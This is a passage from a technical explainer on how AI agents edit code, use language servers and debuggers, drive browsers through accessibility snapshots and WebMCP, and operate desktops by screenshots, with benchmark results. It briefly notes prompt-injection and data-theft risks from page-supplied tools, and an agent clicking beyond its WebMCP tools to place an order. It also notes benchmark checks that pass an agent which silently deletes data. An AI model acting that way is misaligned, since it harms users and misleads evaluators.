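+        self.end = new_start + self.duration
         self.start = new_start
```

The numbers between the `@@` signs mean that two lines starting at line 41 become three. Such numbers are difficult for models. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on several formats and compared its average accuracy on five tests. The model scored 57.1% when it rewrote all the code, 33.2% with patches that the software placed by line number alone, and 54.4% when the software instead located the patches by their surrounding text.

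Rewriting a whole file is accurate but wasteful, because the model has to generate a thousand lines again to change one. Cheng and colleagues trained the model to rewrite whole functions instead, or the whole code when that was shorter. This matched the accuracy of full rewriting and cut time and cost by more than 30% on long code. Larger models may handle line numbers better, but every token they write also adds time and cost.

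Search and replace uses few tokens, but the old text must occur exactly once. If another method in `events.py` also contained `self.start = new_start`, the edit would be ambiguous. The tool should reject it, and the agent could then include the line above, `def move_to(self, new_start):`, to make the match unique. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 known edits into this format and found that 11 failed, all because the old text appeared more than once. Patches handled all 97 correctly but averaged 68 tokens, compared with 48 for search and replace.

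An edit that fails with an error is much less harmful than one that changes the wrong place. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) applied 640 edits with predetermined correct results to 224 Python files, shifting or re-indenting the code before each edit. Patches and exact search and replace never changed the wrong place. After a shift of one line, line-range edits corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits by function name replaced the wrong function 12.7% of the time, even in files that had not changed. SWE-agent reduced the risk of line-range edits by showing the model the current line numbers after every edit.

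The safe formats reject more edits. Exact search and replace succeeded in only 17.6% of the disturbed cases, though an agent can read the file again and retry. Accepting approximate matches raised success to 97.7%, but 2.3% of edits then went to the wrong place. Among edits that changed several places in a file at once, 39% did. Accepting approximate matches may therefore save the agent a step but cause damage that nobody notices.

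An agent can also edit a program's structure instead of its text. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), the model names a function, class or method, and the tool changes that part of the program's syntax tree, which keeps the syntax valid. The model still has to name the right one, because a valid edit to the wrong `move_to` would break room bookings.

### What a language server adds to text search

Text search matches characters, so a search for `move_to` returns the calendar method, the room method and any comment that mentions either. A language server analyses the whole project using the programming language's rules to work out what each name refers to. Editors connect to it through the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which Microsoft introduced so that one server for each language could work with many editors.

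In the calendar program, a language server can trace the call in the test to the definition on line 41 of `events.py`, and list every other reference to that method without including the room method. It can report the type of a value, such as a date and time for `new_start`. It can also find some errors before the program runs, such as a misspelled `self.duraton`. But it would not have flagged the agent's faulty first edit, because the two lines are valid code in either order.

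Studies disagree on how much language servers help agents. *SWE-Master* reports that language-server tools raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 68.4% to 70.4% for MiniMax-M2.1 and from 66.2% to 67.6% for GLM-4.7. Both models also needed slightly fewer turns. In one task, an agent using text search failed after 91 steps. An agent with the language server traced the fault to a function that returned a shared object instead of a copy, and finished in 57 steps.

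These gains amount to ten and seven tasks out of 500. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.4 points in the scores of identical agents run repeatedly on the same benchmark, so chance could account for part of the improvement.

Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found that using a language server usually increased token use. On six tasks that required identifying which file to change, Claude Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with only a language server than with only `grep`, and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, used fewer tokens with the language server. When Opus could use either tool, it never used the language server.

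The language server did better when Opus had to list every call to a function. All the calls Opus reported with it were real, compared with 76% with `grep`, but Opus used 19% more tokens and found no more of the real calls. The benefit depended on how distinctive the function's name was. In the web framework Hono, only 7% of the calls that the `grep` agent reported for `parseAccept` were real, so the language server helped a lot. For `decodeBase64`, every call the `grep` agent reported was real, and the language server didn't improve the results.

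Agents also tend not to use such tools. In a pilot with 20 SWE-bench tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) offered an agent a tool that showed which functions call which, but the agent mostly kept using `grep`. The paper's solution is to write this information into the code as comments, where a text search will find it.

*SWE-Master* and Xu reported conflicting results on whether a language server saves effort, but they used different models and tasks. *SWE-Master* measured complete repairs lasting dozens of turns. Xu used short search tasks in a few small code bases, and many of the tasks already named the relevant function. A language server probably helps most when names are ambiguous and the agent has to trace a bug through several files, though neither study tested that combination directly.

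Editors also use language servers to refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does), commonly to rename a function everywhere at once. Xu had agents rename six functions, each used in two to six files. Agents with `grep` completed every rename. Agents given only the locations of references completed 67%, and adding the text around each location raised this to 83%. The remaining failure came from a comment that mentioned the old name, which a language server does not list as a reference.

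For one function, the server returned only 1 of 14 references until the harness opened the other files. The agents made the edits themselves, so the test did not measure an editor's own rename command. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes an agent that does trigger that command, but it suggests related renames for a developer to accept or reject.

### Debuggers

A debugger pauses a running program so the user can inspect its values and step through it line by line. In the calendar example, pausing after the first edit would have shown the end of the meeting returning to Tuesday.

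Agents have often used debuggers badly. *debug-gym* (2025) gave agents pdb, Python's standard debugger. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One difficulty is that every small debugger command requires another run of the model. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that went through 29 rounds of pdb commands on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy without making clear progress.

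Xiang and colleagues designed a debugger for agents. One request returns the record of a whole function call, including its arguments, the lines that ran, the values they changed and the result. Adding it to two existing agents increased the number of tasks they resolved by 6.2% to 18.5%. *InspectCoder* (2025) also adapts a debugger for a model, and resolved 67.9% of its repair tasks with the debugger and 58.9% without it. In *Debug2Fix*, Garg and Huang (2026) give the debugger to a separate agent that investigates for the main one, and report an improvement of more than 20%. When they gave the debugger commands directly to the main agent, it rarely used them and did no better.

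Magnuson and colleagues isolated the effect of pdb itself by keeping everything else about the agent as similar as possible. They ran each version three times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Shell | Debugger instead of shell | Shell and debugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with the debugger clearly hurt performance, while adding the debugger to the shell made almost no difference. In an earlier single run, Nemotron had scored slightly higher with the debugger than with the shell. Comparisons based on one run, as in some debugger studies, can therefore show the opposite of the true effect.

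The newest models may find many faults without running the program. Daxerer and colleagues put 610 one-line faults into 144 short programs and asked agents to find them. Agents using Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults from the source code alone, and 96.7% to 99.9% after the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar. Encouraging the agents to use a debugger and run code removed about three-fifths of the remaining errors for Luna and Qwen, but multiplied token use by 14.7 to 27. When these tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. They ran small test scripts more often, and kept most of the benefit.

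Models can most easily find faults by reading code alone when the program is short and precisely described. When a fault is spread across a large project, a model may still need to inspect the program as it runs. Even then, the evidence favours tools that summarise the run over tools that make the model step through it. The clearest gains from such tools come from older models. Xiang and colleagues, for example, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their main results.

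### Where a coding agent runs

Some coding agents run inside an IDE, as GitHub's Copilot does in Visual Studio Code. The harness can then use information the editor already has, such as the file the programmer is looking at, unsaved changes and errors from the language server. The programmer sees each edit in place and can correct it immediately.

Other agents, such as Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex, run in a terminal. They work on files on disk, so they do not depend on a particular editor. They can also connect to an editor, where the programmer can select code, ask the agent about it and review the proposed edits. Agents in an IDE or a terminal usually run commands on the programmer's computer. They can use the libraries and test data already there, but a wrong command can damage the programmer's files, which is one reason for approval prompts and sandboxes.

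A third group of agents works on remote machines. The cloud versions of Codex and Copilot copy the project to a computer in a data centre, make the changes there and return a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes for somebody to review before merging. The programmer can start several tasks and turn off their laptop. However, the copy lacks any work the programmer has not uploaded, and the agent can run the tests only if the remote machine has the libraries and services the tests need. The programmer also usually reviews the work after the agent has finished, by which time an early misunderstanding may have affected every file.

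### The Agent Client Protocol

Each pair of terminal agent and editor used to need its own extension, and programmers who chose an agent often had to accept its interface too. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard, replaces these extensions with one shared protocol, as MCP does for connections to tools.

The editor is the client. It usually starts the agent as a program on the same machine and exchanges JSON messages with it through standard input and output. According to the protocol's documentation, the editor and the agent first use `initialize` to agree on a version and exchange lists of supported features. The editor logs in to the agent if necessary, then opens a conversation with `session/new` or resumes an old one with `session/load`. It then sends the programmer's request in `session/prompt`.

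While the agent works, it sends `session/update` messages with parts of its answer, its plan and its tool calls, and the editor displays them. If the programmer interrupts the work, the editor sends `session/cancel`. When the agent stops, it replies to the original `session/prompt` with the reason.

The agent can also send requests to the editor. To read the faulty method, it could send:

```json
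{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "fs/read_text_file",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "sess_81f2",
    "path": "/home/ana/calendar/src/events.py",
    "line": 41,
    "limit": 5
  }
}
```

This does the same job as the earlier `sed` command, but the editor can include the programmer's unsaved changes. The path must be absolute, and line numbers start at 1. With similar requests, the agent can write a file, start a command in a terminal, read its output or stop it. Editors may leave out these file and terminal features, but they must all support `session/request_permission`, which the agent uses to ask the programmer to approve a tool call.

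ACP reuses MCP's data formats where it can and adds its own for features such as displaying diffs. An agent can use both protocols in one task. For example, it might receive a request from an editor through ACP, then look up the related bug report through MCP. ACP's standard methods do not include requests for definitions, references or types. An agent that needs this information has to run its own language server, reach one through a tool or use a custom extension to ACP, even when the editor is already running a language server.

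## How browser agents read and act on web pages

A browser agent works on pages designed for people to look at, so its harness has to extract content the model can read and turn the model's choices into clicks and typing. A coding agent needs less conversion because it reads and changes text files directly.

### Connecting a harness to a browser

Browsers have debugging interfaces, which web developers use to inspect a page while it runs. Chrome's is the Chrome DevTools Protocol. A program connects to the browser and sends it JSON messages that request the DOM or the accessibility tree, run JavaScript in the page, take a screenshot or imitate the mouse and keyboard. This message presses the left mouse button at one point on a page:

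```json
{
  "id": 15,
  "method": "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
  "params": { "type": "mousePressed", "x": 412, "y": 696, "button": "left", "clickCount": 1 }
}
```

The harness normally gives the model simpler tools, and other software translates each call into such messages. A common choice is Playwright, Microsoft's open-source library for controlling browsers, whose MCP server has separate tools for actions such as opening an address, going back, clicking and dragging. Google's counterpart, Chrome DevTools for agents, comes as an MCP server and a command-line program, both now stable according to Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 149)*. Apple has released an MCP server for Safari, and MacStories' *Safari's New MCP Server Is Great for Agents* describes its tools for clicking, scrolling, taking screenshots and converting a page to plain text with simple formatting marks.

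A harness can also work through a browser extension, a program that the user installs in the browser. With the user's permission, an extension can run its own script inside a page or attach to the debugging interface of an open tab. The extension sends what it reads to the harness and carries out the actions the harness sends back.

### From the DOM to numbered elements

In the calendar's week view, the DOM for Tuesday's budget review might look like this:

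```html
<section class="col col--w50" aria-label="Tuesday 8 December">
  <button class="ev ev--b3" data-id="evt_204" style="top:672px;height:48px">
    <svg class="ic" aria-hidden="true">...</svg>
    Budget review, 14:00
  </button>
</section>
```

A model can read this, but much of it only controls the appearance of the page. The accessibility tree keeps mainly each element's role, its name and its place among the other elements. In the format that Playwright's *Snapshots* documents, the same part of the page becomes:

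```
- region "Tuesday 8 December" [ref=e31]:
  - button "Budget review, 14:00" [ref=e32]
```

The labels `e31` and `e32` are element references, which the harness assigns when it takes the snapshot. To open the meeting, the model picks the button by its reference:

```json
{ "name": "browser_click", "arguments": { "target": "e32" } }
```

Playwright looks up the element, scrolls to it if necessary, works out its position and sends the mouse messages. It then returns a new snapshot, which now contains a form:

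```
- dialog "Edit event" [ref=e58]:
  - textbox "Title" [ref=e60]: Budget review
  - textbox "Date" [ref=e62]: 2026-12-08
  - button "Save" [ref=e67]
```

The model makes two more calls, one to enter `2026-12-10` in `e62` and one to click `e67`. If the next snapshot shows the meeting under Thursday, the change has reached the page.

The model can also identify an element with a selector, a rule such as "the button named Save". If the model already knows what is on the page, it can use a selector without taking a new snapshot. Playwright recommends references for most actions because a reference points to the exact element the model has just read about. A selector for "the button named Budget review" would be ambiguous if the week had two buttons with that name.

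### Where page structure falls short

Long pages produce long snapshots, which fill the context window. Playwright lets the model ask for a single branch of the tree, such as Tuesday's column, or limit how many levels it receives. A search tool returns only the matching elements with a few lines around them. The command-line version of Playwright saves each snapshot to a file, so the agent can read the parts it needs, much as a coding agent searches source code. But the search matches literal text, so "budget" will not find a meeting named "Q4 finance sync". Many sites also load the rest of a long list only when the user scrolls, and until then the missing rows are in neither the DOM nor the snapshot.

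Pages also change after the agent has read them. If a colleague's update makes the calendar redraw Tuesday's column, `e32` may no longer exist. Playwright then returns an error that includes an instruction to take a new snapshot. This takes an extra step but does no damage. The result can be worse when a site reuses the same button for a different meeting. A harness that only checks whether the element still exists would click it and open the wrong event.

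An embedded frame (iframe) is a page shown inside another page, such as a payment form in an online shop or the calendar inside a company's internal website. Each frame has its own DOM, and browsers stop scripts on one site from reading a frame that belongs to another. The harness therefore has to read each frame separately and combine the results. Playwright adds the frame's number to each element's reference, so the reference for the budget review inside the first frame might become `f1e32`. A harness that can't read frames separately may leave the whole calendar out of the snapshot.

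Some controls have no accessible name. If a developer draws a gear icon for the settings but never attaches the word "Settings" to it, the snapshot contains a button with nothing to indicate its purpose. Playwright's *Vision Mode* shows an agent taking a screenshot, finding the gear and clicking at its coordinates. The settings panel that opens has labels, so the agent goes back to using references.

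Applications drawn on a canvas are harder still for agents to read. A canvas is a single page element on which a program paints pixels, and web developers use it for maps, charts and image editors. If a calendar painted its week view this way, the DOM could contain one `canvas` element without any details of the meetings. The agent would have to read them from the picture unless the developers supplied a readable version. Google is testing a remedy called HTML-in-Canvas, which lets developers place real page elements inside a canvas, according to Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*. It will help only on sites whose developers adopt it.

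### Adding screenshots

Even a well-labelled page can lose information when a harness reduces it to a tree. A calendar might show declined meetings in grey and tentative ones with stripes, without stating either status in the text. A screenshot shows these details, the layout and anything covering a button, but it doesn't identify the exact element behind each button or show the parts of the page that are out of view.

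Many agents therefore choose elements from the tree and consult the screenshot when appearance matters. Playwright can add each element's position and size to the snapshot, so the model can match a grey box in the screenshot to the reference `e32` and use that reference to click it. Some harnesses draw the reference numbers onto the screenshot instead.

Playwright's developers advise agents to start with snapshots, which use fewer tokens and identify elements exactly, and to add screenshots only where snapshots are insufficient. This advice is not the result of a published test.

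### Whose browser the agent uses

A website recognises a signed-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends with each request. Browsers keep cookies in a profile, along with history and saved passwords. The agent's access to the user's accounts therefore depends on which browser and profile it uses:

| Placement | Example | Available logins | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
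| The user's own browser | Codex with OpenAI's Chrome extension | Every account already signed in | A mistake can affect any of those accounts |
| A separate profile | ChatGPT's built-in browser | Accounts the user signs in to there | The user has to sign in again |
| A remote browser | Cloudflare's Browser Run | Accounts somebody signs in to there | It cannot normally reach pages on the user's own network |

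An agent working in the user's own browser can start at once because the calendar is already open and signed in. Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge are built into the browser. The same access that makes these agents convenient also makes them dangerous, because unless something restricts them, they can act as the user on the email or bank account in the next tab as well as on the calendar.

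A separate profile limits this exposure to the accounts a task needs. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps its own state, so someone signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again. OpenAI previously offered a separate browser, Atlas, but retired it in 2026 and moved its functions into ChatGPT. Apple's Safari server runs on the user's Mac without access to AutoFill or other browsing activity, according to WebKit's *Introducing the Safari MCP server for web developers*. The page contents and screenshots it captures still go to the agent, and may then go to the company that runs the model.

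A remote browser runs in a data centre, so a long task can continue after the user closes the laptop. Cloudflare lets a developer start a session with one command and watch it through a live view. Running the browser remotely protects the user's computer from whatever the browser downloads, but it doesn't protect accounts that someone has signed in to there, such as a calendar. Some websites also block traffic from data centres.

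### WebMCP: tools supplied by the page

With all these methods, the agent has to work out what a page can do from an interface made for people. A web calendar's code, for example, already contains a function that moves an event when someone drags it to another day. WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that would let the page offer such functions to an agent as tools.

Engineers at Microsoft and Google edit the draft specification in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. The name is misleading. A WebMCP tool has a name, a description and a schema like an MCP tool, but the page registers it with the browser and runs no MCP server. In the syntax that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document for Chrome, the calendar could register its function like this:

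```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "change_event",
  description: "Move a calendar event to a new start time and notify the guests.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      event_id: { type: "string" },
      new_start: { type: "string", description: "For example 2026-12-10T14:00" }
    },
    required: ["event_id", "new_start"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
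  execute: async ({ event_id, new_start }) => {
    await moveEvent(event_id, new_start);
    return `Moved ${event_id} to ${new_start}`;
  }
});
```

`moveEvent` is the function the page already uses. An agent running in the page or in an extension finds the tool and calls it:

```js
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool = tools.find(t => t.name === "change_event");
const result = await document.modelContext.executeTool(tool, {
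  event_id: "evt_204",
  new_start: "2026-12-10T14:00"
});
```

An agent built into the browser gets the list of tools internally, so it does not need this code. As with the MCP version, the model needs the event's identifier, so the page should also register a tool that lists events.

The annotation marks the call as one with significant or irreversible effects, since nobody can recall the emails to the guests. A browser may respond by asking the user first. Two other annotations mark tools that only read data and tools whose output may contain untrusted text, such as meeting titles written by outsiders. The annotations are only hints, and WebMCP cannot detect a false one, such as a read-only label on a tool that deletes data.

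Developers can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding attributes for the tool's name and description. freshman.tech's guide *WebMCP* (2026) explains that the browser builds the tool's schema from the form's fields. Unless the developer adds `toolautosubmit`, the agent fills in the form but the user has to press the submit button.

Tools last only as long as the page that registered them. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) notes that each new page must register its own, and that the tools share the user's signed-in state but do not bypass the site's access checks. An agent may arrive at a page before its tools are registered. Chrome 160 adds a method that pages can use to request that agents wait, currently for up to 10 seconds, according to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates*. A frame from another site cannot register tools unless the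 surrounding page allows it.

Code from older WebMCP tutorials often fails because the interface has changed. An April copy of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification used `navigator.modelContext`, which the group has since replaced with `document.modelContext`. In early September, Chrome's documentation required the arguments of `executeTool` as a JSON string, but the draft specification already took a JavaScript object. By mid-October, Chrome's documentation had also switched to an object.

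### The Chrome trial and the other browsers

Chrome offers WebMCP through an origin trial, which lets websites that sign up use an experimental feature with their real visitors for a limited time. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial for Chrome 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in version 157. Google's change log of November 26 describes an addition in version 160 and still labels WebMCP an origin trial, so the schedule appears to have slipped. Microsoft runs its own trial and offers WebMCP for testing in Edge 159 or later.

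Some large companies are adopting WebMCP before the standard is finished. In August 2026, Shopify announced WebMCP tools on every shop that uses its Liquid templates, and OpenAI added support to ChatGPT's built-in browser, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. When a page has tools, ChatGPT shows an arrow in the address bar that the user can click to see what the tools do.

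Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June. Its main argument, quoted in Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026), is that if an agent can't use a page's controls, the page's semantics have a gap, and fixing it in ordinary HTML would also help people who use screen readers. The team also objected that a tool's description may not match what the tool does (hidde.blog, *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*). A button's label can also be wrong, although a person can at least see the button.

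Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has expressed interest in the JavaScript version and is discussing changes to it, but had not settled its formal position by late October. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the specification, reported this in *Incubation* (2026), a review record from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole.

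Farolino argues that better HTML would not be enough because many actions, such as filtering a list or adding a layer to a picture, don't fit a form. An engineer deploying WebMCP on Shopify's shops gives similar examples, including searching a shop's policies and switching between product variants. Farolino also reports that by early August, pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools only about 20,000 times. Every page registers its tools afresh, so a few busy sites could account for most of the total. The figures are evidence that the developers taking part prefer JavaScript, but not that HTML would have been inadequate for their tasks.

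The TAG had not reached a verdict by October 26. In an interim comment, it accepts that agents working through page controls can be slow and unreliable, and that WebMCP addresses this. Its members worry that sites will put functions into tools that people cannot reach, and neglect the accessible pages that would serve everyone. In *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, Valkhof (2026) suggests that browsers also show these tools to people, as page features. That would meet part of the TAG's concern, but people would still need a usable form for entering the tool's arguments.

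### What a site gains and risks

The main benefit of offering agents tools is a shorter and less ambiguous path through a site. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a booking page, where an agent chooses from either more than 40 DOM elements or three tools. The tools call the site's functions and do not depend on where the buttons are, so a redesign of the page need not break them. The site also keeps the user on its own page, where the result appears as it would after a click.

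However, WebMCP does not bring in visitors, because an agent has to open a page before it can find the tools there (Nabors, 2026, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*). Shops that earn money from advertisements and suggested purchases may even lose income if agents go straight to the product.

Providing tools also creates work for the site's developers. Chromium's developers warn that a site may have to duplicate functions if its existing code is too closely tied to the visible interface. The draft may also change again. Each tool needs the same security checks as any other way into the account, because it runs with the user's login. OpenAI warns that tools may expose functions the page did not previously offer, which creates new risks of data theft and prompt injection. ChatGPT therefore reviews each call and the data it would send, and asks the user before purchases, deletions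 and other sensitive actions.

Leaving an action out of a page's WebMCP tools does not prevent an agent from taking it, because WebMCP does not stop an agent from using the page's other controls, according to Microsoft's documentation. The example shop in the freshman.tech guide has tools that can fill a basket and open the checkout but none that can place an order, and the guide concludes that the agent can't reach the "Place order" button. That is true only if the agent is restricted to WebMCP tools, since an agent that can also click could still place the order.

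## How agents operate applications through the screen

An agent that works only through the screen has to find every control and read every value in an image.

### One cycle from screenshot to screenshot

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in the June total in a small spreadsheet of office supplies. The task comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a study by a company that tests AI models. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the context along with the request. The model reads the June figures for paper, ink and tape, which are 130, 52 and 18, and finds the empty total in cell C5. It then writes a tool call with a position:

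```json
{ "name": "click", "arguments": { "x": 500, "y": 250 } }
```

The harness converts this position into screen pixels and has the operating system simulate a left click there. The click goes to whatever is at that point when it arrives, so if a notification has covered the cell since the screenshot, the notification receives the click.

A second screenshot shows a border around C5, so the model types `200` and presses Enter. The third shows 200 in the cell and the word "Saved" at the top of the window, and the model ends the task. If the border had appeared around C6 instead, the model could have clicked again before typing.

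Applications take time to redraw, so the harness has to wait before each new screenshot. The tests in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, paused for three seconds after every action. One model averaged 190 actions per task, so the pauses alone took more than nine minutes of the average task.

Screenshots also fill the context window. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes a harness that deletes the ten oldest screenshots whenever the total reaches twenty, but keeps the text. If the model will need a number from a screenshot later, it has to write the number down before the screenshot is deleted.

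### From coordinates to pixels

Suppose the model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. The scale has a thousand steps, so on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels the harness converts the click at (500, 250) roughly like this:

```
x = 500 / 1000 × 1920 = 960
y = 250 / 1000 × 1080 = 270
```

One unit is 1.92 pixels across and 1.08 pixels down. A button 20 pixels wide therefore spans about 10 units, and a model that aims for the middle misses if it is off by more than about 5 units, or half a percent of the screen's width. On a screen with twice as many pixels in each direction, a 20-pixel button spans about 5 units, and the margin falls to 2 or 3 units.

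Other models give positions in pixels of the image they received. If the harness shrinks the screenshot to half its width and height to save tokens, the model will put the same cell at (480, 135), and the harness must double both numbers. Shrinking also removes detail. The 20-pixel button is now 10 pixels wide, and small text may blur.

### How models learn to find a control

Grounding means matching an intended action to the right control or position on the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck recall that two years ago, agents could not click precisely without help. Some harnesses drew numbered marks over the controls, so the model only had to choose a number. Others used two models, one to decide on the next step, such as clicking "Save", and another to find the button. With enough training, neither method proved necessary, and the same model that writes code can now write click coordinates as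 ordinary text.

Developers can produce the training data automatically. The software that draws an interface records each control's identity and position, and a program can pair this record with a screenshot. The model receives the screenshot and the name of a control and learns to predict the control's position. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on whole tasks that other programs generate and check.

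A grounding test similarly gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, and counts its answer as correct if the point falls inside the target. ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots of dense professional software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), so it missed about one target in 14. If every click in a task were that difficult, an agent would get ten in a row right on the first try only 47% of the time. Most tasks include easier targets, though, and an agent can often correct a miss after the next screenshot.

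When an agent clicks just outside a button that stands alone, usually nothing happens, but in a crowded toolbar the click triggers the neighbouring command.

Some controls are hard to use even for a model that clicks precisely. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with icon buttons that have no text and options that look alike. Agents can also miss status information between screenshots if it appears only briefly or only while the pointer hovers over something. They also struggle when a control's position or label changes from one screen to the next.

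Liu and colleagues tested how interface design affects agents by building pairs of interfaces with similar functions. One interface in each pair followed conventional design rules, and the other added features such as lasting status messages, stable layouts and explicit back buttons. The additions raised agents' success on the affected tasks by up to 46 percentage points, and people who tried both versions found the new ones no harder to use. The agents used small models, so the strongest current models would probably gain less.

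### Several actions for one screenshot

In the spreadsheet task, the model could have sent the click, the number and the Enter key together. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness accepts up to 16 inputs at once, carries them out in order and then takes one screenshot. *OSWorld 2.0* measured the effect of such batching on Claude Opus 4.8:

| Average per task | One action at a time | Batched |
|---|---|---|
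| Rounds with the model | 190.5 | 103 |
| Tool calls | 190.5 | 481.8 |
| Tokens written | 259,500 | 224,000 |
| Cost | $76.10 | $72.40 |

Batching cut the number of rounds by nearly half but the cost by only 5%, probably because the model made more than twice as many calls and still wrote almost as much text. With batching, the model completed 20.6% of the tasks instead of 18.5%, a difference of about two tasks out of 108.

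The main benefit of sending several actions in one round is speed, since every round adds a delay. But as with calls written as code, the model doesn't receive the intermediate results. If the first click selects the wrong cell, the typing that follows overwrites that cell's contents.

### When desktop agents read accessibility data

Like browser agents, desktop agents often combine screenshots with the accessibility tree. The tree can give the exact positions of small controls, as well as details that may be hard to see in a screenshot, such as whether a box is ticked.

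*OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects training examples from specialist software. It records a screenshot and the accessibility data at each step, and checks every proposed action against both. It can also use the accessibility data to enter commands automatically in an application's command box.

Using commands instead of menus can greatly reduce the number of actions an agent needs. In ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, an agent needed 10 actions to display hydrogen bonds through menus and dialogs. It needed three to click the command box, type the equivalent command and press Enter, and only one with a tool that submits the command directly.

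### How OSWorld checks a result

OSWorld, a widely used benchmark by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tests agents on 369 whole tasks in real web and desktop applications. There are usually many ways to do what the user asked, so the benchmark checks the final state of the computer rather than the steps the agent took.

For each task, a configuration file puts the computer into a fixed starting state, with the right files in place and the right windows open. The agent then works until it finishes or runs out of steps. Afterwards, the benchmark's software retrieves the relevant files or settings, and one of 134 evaluation functions compares them with the required result. For the supplies spreadsheet, a function could open the saved file and check that C5 contains 200. The agent would pass whether it reached the cell with the mouse or the arrow keys.

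The checks can miss mistakes that their writers did not anticipate. If a function looks only at cell C5, an agent that fills in the total but also deletes a row further down will pass. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reports serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it describes as not unusual for a benchmark. The errors include wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, and checks that are too strict or too lax.

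### From 12% to 86%

In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The models struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how the applications worked. In July 2025, the developers released OSWorld-Verified, in which they had repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to August 7, 2026. These models worked only through the screen, with a limit of 100 steps:

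| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The highest score on the whole list is 90.2%, from a system that also runs code. Fable 5 scored well above the human result, but the comparison is approximate because people took the original version of the test. Each score in the table also comes from a single run.

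Few leading systems read the accessibility tree. Only AutoGLM-OS-9B, in August 2025, scored above 35% while using it. A version without it scored slightly higher a month later, at 48.0% instead of 47.3%, although its developers may have changed other things too.

A person typically needs about two minutes to complete an OSWorld task, compared with about 1.6 hours for a task in *OSWorld 2.0*, which appeared in June 2026. In one of the new tasks, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old-fashioned company website. It has to follow a guide, find the right amounts in receipts, emails and bank records, and take account of a message that arrives while it is working. Some tasks include a simulated user who answers the agent's questions.

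The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have an average of 27 checkpoints each, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, passed 54.8% of the new benchmark's checkpoints by weight but completed only 20.6% of its tasks. None of the models in the comparison completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents could handle the controls, but they lost track of requirements, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked.

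Newer models do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives one score for each model, which could measure either completed tasks or partial credit, so neither score can be compared directly with the 20.6%.

A screen benchmark measures more than clicking, because an agent can open a terminal window and type commands. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 78% of GPT-5.5's activity involved code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7's was split about equally between these and the graphical interface.

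### Fifty-two office tasks

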